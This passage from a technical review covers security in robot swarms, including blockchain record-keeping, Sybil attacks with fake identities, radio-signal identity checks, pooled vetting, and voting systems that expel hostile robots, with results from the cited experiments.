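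The system also requires a control program that always gives the same output for the same input. The voter rule makes random choices, so it does not qualify, although a designer could perhaps generate those choices from a number known to the auditors. Existing robots would need new hardware, and the cheap chips could not keep up with sensors that produce a lot of data, such as laser scanners. The guarantee does not cover attackers with the time and tools to alter the chips.

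The delay before shutdown matters most for fast robots. Gandhi and colleagues mention warehouse robots that travel at 8 metres a second. Such a robot would cover 32 metres in the four seconds between audits in most of the simulations. They suggest keeping robots further apart where a collision could do lasting damage.

### The dispute over blockchains in swarms

A blockchain gives all the robots the same record of who reported what, and a robot cannot later deny a report it has signed. Strobel and colleagues add that an operator can recover the history of a mission from a single surviving robot. The objections are about the resources needed to keep such a record and how much it can prove.

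Computing load was a serious problem for the early designs. In the 2018 simulations, a message took up about 160 bytes instead of the usual 2 to 4, and robots had to solve puzzles to add blocks. The token economy replaced the puzzles with a fixed list of robots that add the blocks, and a majority of them must agree on the record. On real Pi-pucks, the blockchain software raised average processor use from 5 to 31 per cent, and memory use from 25 to at most 41 per cent in an hour. With 120 simulated robots, the record grew to 73.6 megabytes in ten hours, which is small compared with the robots' 16-gigabyte memory cards.

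This is a good answer for robots like the Pi-puck, which has 512 megabytes of working memory. But Gandhi and colleagues note that some robots have only a few kilobytes, and the simple voting rules can run on those.

Delay is harder to remove. The token economy added at most one block every 15 seconds, and *Swarm Oracle* added one about every 10. Shorter intervals would produce more conflicting versions of the record, because robots would add new blocks before the previous ones had spread. Strobel and colleagues therefore recommend using the record for decisions that affect safety and leaving urgent ones to each robot, without the record's protection.

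A split network can also produce conflicting records. In the token economy's design, each robot in a swarm of 24 may add only one of any 13 consecutive blocks. If the swarm splits in half, each half can add only 12 blocks before it has to stop. This limits how much the two records can differ, but it also keeps the contract from advancing until the halves reconnect. An attacker might exploit a split to gain a majority among the robots still in contact, and no version of the method works if most of the swarm is hostile.

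Strobel and colleagues reply that short splits did little harm in their tests. Even eight robots that were out of contact most of the time reached agreement. For longer splits, they suggest having robots gather periodically, using drones to carry messages between the groups, or using newer kinds of shared record that tolerate separation.

Some swarms may not need a blockchain. Strobel and colleagues argue that its components are the minimum needed for a tamper-proof system among robots that do not trust one another. Yet Wardega and colleagues' robots reach the same blocklist without one, because the order in which accusations arrive does not affect the result. Order matters for tokens, because without an agreed order a robot could spend the same deposit twice. *Swarm Oracle* acknowledges that a blockchain is not strictly necessary, but defends it as a ready-made way to order reports, track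 tokens and prevent double spending.

The most basic objection is that a blockchain, like a digital signature, cannot show whether a report is true, so it can store false sensor readings as well as true ones. Pacheco's doctoral thesis, also titled *Swarm Oracle*, calls this the oracle problem and treats it as a fundamental limit on the use of blockchains in swarms. His answer is to have many robots observe the same thing independently and accept only what enough of them confirm.

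That works if several robots can reach the same place and do not all make the same mistake. The experiments with coloured landmarks tested the first condition better than the second. The correct colour values were unknown, so the experimenters measured error against the average of the honest robots' readings, and an error common to all the cameras would not have shown up.

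## Fake identities and swarms that admit new robots

Asking several robots to confirm a report helps only if each confirmation comes from a different robot. In a Sybil attack, one adversary poses as many robots and can supply the confirmations itself. For illustration, suppose all nineteen honest depot robots back site A and one hostile robot backs site B. B loses by 19 votes to 1. If the hostile robot invents nineteen more identities, B wins by 20 to 19. If the swarm added ten honest robots, the hostile robot would need only ten more fake identities to win by the same margin.

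Every defence that counts robots is vulnerable to fake identities. W-MSR with F = 2 discards at most two extreme values on each side, so three identities are enough to get a false value past it. Under Wardega and colleagues' pairing rule, each Byzantine identity can make the swarm ignore one honest robot, so nineteen fake accusers could make it ignore all nineteen honest ones. Signatures stop an attacker from using an existing robot's name, but not from inventing identities and generating a valid key for each.

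A swarm with a fixed membership can avoid fake identities if the operator gives every robot a list of the members' public keys before the mission and the robots ignore anyone else. Strobel and colleagues object that creating and distributing the list introduces a single point of failure, and that no robot can join later. A swarm with one owner can often accept both drawbacks, but an open swarm, which robots may join or leave while it is working, has to require resources for each identity, check identities against physical signals, or control who gets in and what newcomers may do.

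### Making identities costly

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that resource tests give little protection against fake identities when no trusted authority certifies members. Computers on a network can test one another by demanding something scarce, such as a fast reply, a large amount of storage or the solution to a puzzle. But an attacker with five times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can pass as five members. The tests must also be simultaneous, or the attacker can use the same resources for one identity after another. An open swarm can hardly meet this condition if its robots arrive at different times.

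Letting members vouch for newcomers does not keep out fake identities. If five vouchers are enough, five hostile members can admit any number of fakes. Even one attacker with minimal resources can get several identities admitted if honest members test newcomers at different times, because it can show a different identity to each group of five. With twenty honest members, it gets four identities. A system that tolerates faults in a third of its identities would then tolerate them in only a twelfth of its machines.

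Strobel and colleagues tested a charge for reporting in the last of their 2020 tile-counting experiments. As in their main experiment, the attackers always reported 0 when the true share was 0.75. Under linear consensus and W-MSR, each attacker also invented a new identity every second, and one attacker was enough to cause large errors.

The robots' limited memory helps explain this. Each robot updates its estimate every 45 seconds but stores only the last nineteen messages, so an attacker that stays in range for nineteen seconds can fill the memory with zeros. A robot that has just measured 0.75 then computes 0.75/20, or about 0.04. W-MSR discards two of the zeros and computes 0.75/18, also about 0.04.

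The smart contract withstood the attack because each report required a deposit of 40 tokens. Robots started with no tokens and earned 5 for every block they added to the shared record. The swarm added about one block a second, so an average robot needed 160 seconds to earn one deposit. A robot whose reports were all rejected could afford only about six in a 1,000-second run.

However, the attackers did not forge identities against the contract, but sent as many reports as they could afford under their own names. Strobel and colleagues reasoned that a new identity would have no tokens, and that dividing tokens among several identities would only slow the attack. This is sound for a contract that judges reports regardless of who sent them. But the experiment tested only whether charging for reports prevents flooding, and did not test how well a contract that gave every identity one vote would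 resist forged identities.

A charge makes influence depend on wealth instead of the number of identities, which helps only if wealth is hard to get. In these experiments, a robot with a faster computer would have earned more tokens, which is consistent with Douceur's argument. The later token economy has a different weakness. It pays every robot a basic income, so if an open swarm paid that income to anyone who joined, an attacker could earn tokens by forging identities.

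### Checking that every identity has a body

Douceur's proof assumes that the machines have no direct physical knowledge of one another. Robots often do, since they can see their neighbours and measure where a radio signal comes from. In *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2015) used such radio measurements to detect fake identities with ordinary Wi-Fi cards.

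A receiving robot turns on the spot and measures how much signal power arrives from each direction. Walls and obstacles reflect the signal, so these measurements act as a fingerprint of the sender's location. Two identities that transmit from the same antenna have nearly the same fingerprint. The receiver also checks whether the signal comes from the direction of the sender's reported position. It combines the two tests into a score between 0 and 1 and treats a sender that scores below 0.5 as fake.

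Gil and colleagues tested the method indoors with a quadcopter as the receiver and up to ten wheeled robots as senders. They compared it with a simpler method that uses only signal strength.

| Attacker | Fingerprint: fakes detected | Fingerprint: genuine robots flagged | Signal strength: fakes detected | Signal strength: genuine robots flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
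| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Changing its power for each identity | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

An attacker can defeat the simpler method by varying the transmission power between identities, so that each appears to be at a different distance. This does not affect the fingerprint, which uses the ratio between the signals at two antennas on the receiver.

The method works less well in open spaces. In a chamber that absorbed reflections, a genuine robot almost exactly in line with the attacker looked fake, though three degrees of separation were enough to tell them apart. On open ground, a hostile robot might therefore discredit an honest one by lining up with it. Gil and colleagues also assume that each attacker has a single antenna. An attacker with several transmitters placed around the site could give its identities different fingerprints.

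*Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* (2020) describes lightweight tags that alter the paths of radio signals, so that a robot with one antenna can recognise distinct senders even when attackers collude. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out that radio checks can give only probabilistic guarantees because signals are noisy. It proposes a firmer defence for when an attacker copies an existing robot. All the copies share that robot's signature, so the other robots can treat them as one type, however many there are. This defence does not cover identities the attacker invents.

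Drones can also check by sight whether an identity belongs to a physical drone. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026) reports 2,350 missions in which one compromised drone ran fake identities while the team mapped an unknown space. The strictest defences accept map data only from identities whose bodies a drone has seen. An attacker can defeat a simple version of this check by claiming that a fake identity is right next to a real drone, so a drone checking that position sees a body. The drones therefore have to assign each body to only one identity.

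### Pooling judgements about who is real

A single robot's radio measurements are often wrong, and it may need many of them to judge every neighbour correctly. Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil (2021), in *Crowd Vetting*, reduced the number by having robots share their judgements:

1. Every robot broadcasts several messages. For each neighbour, a receiver adds up the scores of the messages and provisionally trusts that neighbour if the average is at least one half.
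2. Each robot sends its neighbours a list of the robots it provisionally trusts.
3. To reach a final judgement about a neighbour, a robot takes a majority vote among the robots that it trusts and that have also judged that neighbour.

The third step can work even though fakes can vote for one another, if the first step has already excluded most of them. Suppose there are 100 honest robots and 1,000 fakes, all in contact, and each score is either right or wrong, with a five in six chance of being right. After one message, a robot would provisionally trust about 167 fakes, which is more than the total number of honest robots. After seven messages, it would trust about 18 fakes and nearly all the honest robots, so the honest robots would win the vote.

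The method assumes that each score is right with probability at least ½ + ε, for some ε above zero, and that errors are independent. It also assumes that the robots communicate in synchronised rounds and that the membership stays the same. Hostile robots that forge no identities can pass the radio test and still send false lists. Among the robots that can judge any given neighbour, the honest ones must outnumber these attackers. The smallest such margin is called τ.

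Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues proved that a robot's final list is correct with probability at least 1 − δ from round r* onwards, where

r* = log(2·l·n / (δ·ε²·τ)) / (τ·ε²) + log(2·eᵉ·d / τ) / ε²,

rounded up, plus one. Here l is the number of honest robots, n the number of identities, d the largest number of neighbours any honest robot has, and e is about 2.718. "Correct" means that the robot identifies every fake and every robot that creates fakes. Hidden attackers stay on the list of trusted robots, so the swarm still needs some other defence against them.

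When every robot shares many honest neighbours with every other one, τ is large and the first term is close to zero, so the number of rounds hardly depends on the size of the swarm. A robot working alone needs more rounds as the number of identities grows. The table compares the two cases in simulation, giving the number of rounds needed for at least a 50% chance that the lists are correct. The simulated swarm is fully connected, with ε = 1/3, ten Sybil identities for every honest robot, and half as many hidden attackers as honest robots.

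| Honest robots | Working alone | Pooling judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 10 |
| 100 | 32 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 6 |

For 100 honest robots, the formula gives at least 40 rounds, so the guarantee is much more conservative than the simulated performance. Assuming independent errors could be optimistic in practice. If a wall distorts a robot's signal for one receiver, it will probably distort the next message in the same way, so sending more messages will not correct the error. Neighbours in other places might correct it, which is another reason to consult them.

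Removing fakes also protects defences that depend on the layout of the network. In an example from Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues with twelve robots and two fakes, the network appears robust enough for W-MSR to tolerate one attacker, but without the fakes it can tolerate none. In random networks of twenty honest robots, fakes also raised the apparent algebraic connectivity, the number that Saulnier and colleagues' robots use to decide whether to move closer together. A swarm under attack could spread out because it appeared well connected.

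The flocking test used thirteen simulated robots that followed a target moving at 2 metres a second. After ten seconds, an attacker took control of three robots, and each of the three created one fake identity close to an honest robot. The honest robots moved away to avoid colliding with the compromised robots and the fakes. Without vetting, this pushed the flock back far enough for the target to escape. With vetting, the honest robots ignored the fakes in time and drove around the three compromised robots, which could not block enough space alone.

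This test was an illustration with few fakes, and the attackers pushed the flock back slowly. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues also derive the shortest time in which a perfect attack could make the flock lose its target, which is about 0.13 seconds with the test's speeds and settings. All the rounds of vetting would have to fit into that time to guarantee that the flock could recover.

### Small lies that follow the average

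Even if every identity belongs to a separate robot, an open swarm still has to deal with hostile newcomers. Zakir and colleagues studied this problem in their 2026 work on access control, using the tile-counting task with 25 per cent white tiles. They first showed that honest newcomers can help. On a floor of 15.4 square metres, more than four times the usual size, twelve honest robots struggled to estimate the share of white tiles. When more honest robots joined every two minutes until there were thirty, the error fell towards zero.

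They then opened the earlier token economy to new members. Their contract accepts reports within 0.10 of the shared estimate, stricter than the 0.2 described earlier. The system still worked when robots that always reported 0 joined a healthy swarm of eight one at a time. It failed when half of the original eight were Byzantine, even though all the newcomers were honest. If the Byzantine robots report 0, the first estimate is about 0.125, which is more than 0.10 below a typical honest report of 0.25. The contract rejects such a report, so adding honest robots does not help.

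A cleverer attacker can join later. Zakir and colleagues programmed "smart" Byzantine robots to report 0.09 less than the swarm's current average, with a little random variation so that their reports would not be identical. These reports always fall within the tolerance. As they pull the average down, the range of acceptable reports also moves down, so the next false report can be lower still.

The damage depends on the attackers' share of the reports. Suppose honest reports average 0.25, a third of reports come from smart robots, and the swarm takes a new average in each round. The average m settles where

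m = (2/3) · 0.25 + (1/3) · (m − 0.09),

which gives 0.205, or 4.5 percentage points too low. If half the reports are false, m is 0.16. At 60 per cent it would be 0.115, but before it got there the contract would start rejecting typical honest reports as outliers. After that, little would stop the attackers from taking the estimate down to zero. Clustered tiles make this easier, because many honest reports are far from 0.25 to begin with.

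### Voting on who may stay

Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a vote among the robots. They call this a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group run by votes and smart contracts. The smart contract only counts the votes and does not itself identify hostile robots.

About every eight minutes, or when the contract prompts them, the robots examine one another's recent reports. A vote starts once at least half of the swarm, and at least five robots, have proposed one. Each eligible robot then submits a list of suspects. After five blocks, the contract expels any robot that appears on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it. The original members can vote from the start, but newcomers must first submit either one or ten valid reports, depending on the experiment.

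Each robot can keep its method of choosing suspects private, so an attacker cannot read the threshold from the contract. In the experiments, though, all the honest robots used the same method. They first looked for three or more robots with almost identical reports, which they took as a sign of collusion. If they found none, they listed robots whose reports were unusually far from the average, using a threshold that widened when reports varied more. Byzantine robots voted against the robots whose reports were closest to the average.

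The three experiments differed in who was there at the start and who arrived.

| Experiment | Original swarm | New robots for each expulsion | Other arrivals | Chance that a new robot is Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing attackers | 8 honest, 4 Byzantine | 3 | None | 50% |
| Preventing a takeover | 12 honest | 2 | After 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes | 100% |
| Growing safely | 12 honest | 2 | After 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes | 50% |

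Each run lasted an hour, and no Byzantine robots joined in the last fifteen minutes.

The takeover experiment was the hardest. Two Byzantine robots arrived at each scheduled time, ten in all, which would have made up 45 per cent of the swarm if no robots had been expelled. But two more joined after every expulsion, even when the expelled robot was Byzantine. With a probation of one report, the Byzantine share peaked near 100 per cent and stayed high because newcomers could vote almost immediately and helped to expel the original members. With a probation of ten reports, the share still reached 80 per cent, but most of these robots had no vote. The honest robots expelled them faster than they could gain voting rights, and the share fell below a third by the end.

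That recovery came after attackers had stopped arriving. It is good evidence that a swarm can recover from a wave of hostile newcomers if it keeps control of the vote, but weaker evidence that the swarm could withstand attackers that kept arriving indefinitely.

The longer probation also did better in the other experiments. When a third of the original robots were Byzantine, it led to fewer mistaken expulsions of honest robots. With either probation, the Byzantine share stayed around a third against smart attackers and the estimate within 5 percentage points of the truth, which agrees with the rough calculation above. In the growth experiment, the swarm nearly tripled before shrinking. With the longer probation, it ended at almost twice its original size, with nearly all the smart attackers gone.

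Zakir and colleagues ran only ten simulations for each condition. They also ran the takeover experiment on real robots, once for each combination of attacker and probation, starting with eight robots on one square metre of floor and adding more until there were 24. The numbers of robots changed in broadly the same way as in matching simulations, but single runs can't show how often the defence would fail.

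### What expulsion costs the swarm

The vote also expelled honest robots, especially when the attackers were smart. One reason is that as honest robots' estimates converge on the right answer, several of them send nearly the same report, and the rule for catching coordinated liars marks them as suspects. The problem was worse in the growth experiment because crowding made the reports vary more.

Mistaken expulsions can also stop the shared record. Only the twelve original robots may add blocks, so honest newcomers cannot replace those that are expelled. As in the token economy, a minimum number must remain active, in this case seven. If the swarm expels six of the original robots, it can no longer record reports or votes, so it cannot remove the remaining attackers. Zakir and colleagues attribute the low number of expulsions under the short probation to such stalls.

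Like the token economy's filter, the rule for choosing suspects works only when all the robots estimate the same quantity. Zakir and colleagues acknowledge this and present the voting system, not the rule, as their contribution. Another task would need its own rule, and the error rates from tile counting would not apply to it.

The attackers in the experiments were also easier to detect than others might be. All the smart robots reported about 0.09 below the average, so their reports were close together despite the random variation. Attackers that knew how the honest robots looked for collusion could spread their reports out, but this would pull the estimate down more slowly.

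The experiments also did not include a Sybil attack. Zakir and colleagues prevented one by limiting how many robots could join, but the simulation enforced that limit and treated every arrival as a separate robot. A real open swarm would need a way to verify that each arrival is a separate robot, perhaps a radio check like crowd vetting before probation begins. Nobody has tested crowd vetting and probation together, and crowd vetting assumes that no robots join while it is under way.

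### The patient attacker

A hostile robot could get around probation by sending ten honest reports to gain a vote, and only then starting to lie or to list honest robots as suspects. With twelve honest voters, twelve attackers that did this would control half of the lists, which is enough to expel any robot. They would also profit, because the contract divides an expelled robot's tokens among those that voted against it.

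Zakir and colleagues discuss such delayed attacks but did not test them. Their Byzantine robots sent false reports from the moment they joined, so the longer probation gave the honest robots more time to catch them. It would not help catch a robot that had not yet done anything wrong, but it would delay that robot and make it contribute ten honest reports first, which may deter an attacker who needs to act quickly.

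As a remedy, Zakir and colleagues suggest judging robots on their whole history, whereas the version they tested looks only at recent rounds. A long history could make a sudden change harder to notice. Suppose a robot sends ten reports of 0.25 and then five of 0.16. Its recent reports are 0.09 too low, but its average over all fifteen is only 0.03 too low. They also mention letting reputation fade with time, which would stop a robot from relying on old good behaviour, and making a vote count for more the longer a robot maintains it. The second idea would slow down attackers that all turned hostile at once and give the honest robots time to respond.

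The drone missions did include fake identities that built up trust slowly. However, no honest drones joined or left, and the compromised drone never lied under its own name. Neither set of experiments therefore tested a patient attacker with a real body and a single identity that is admitted to a swarm already at work.
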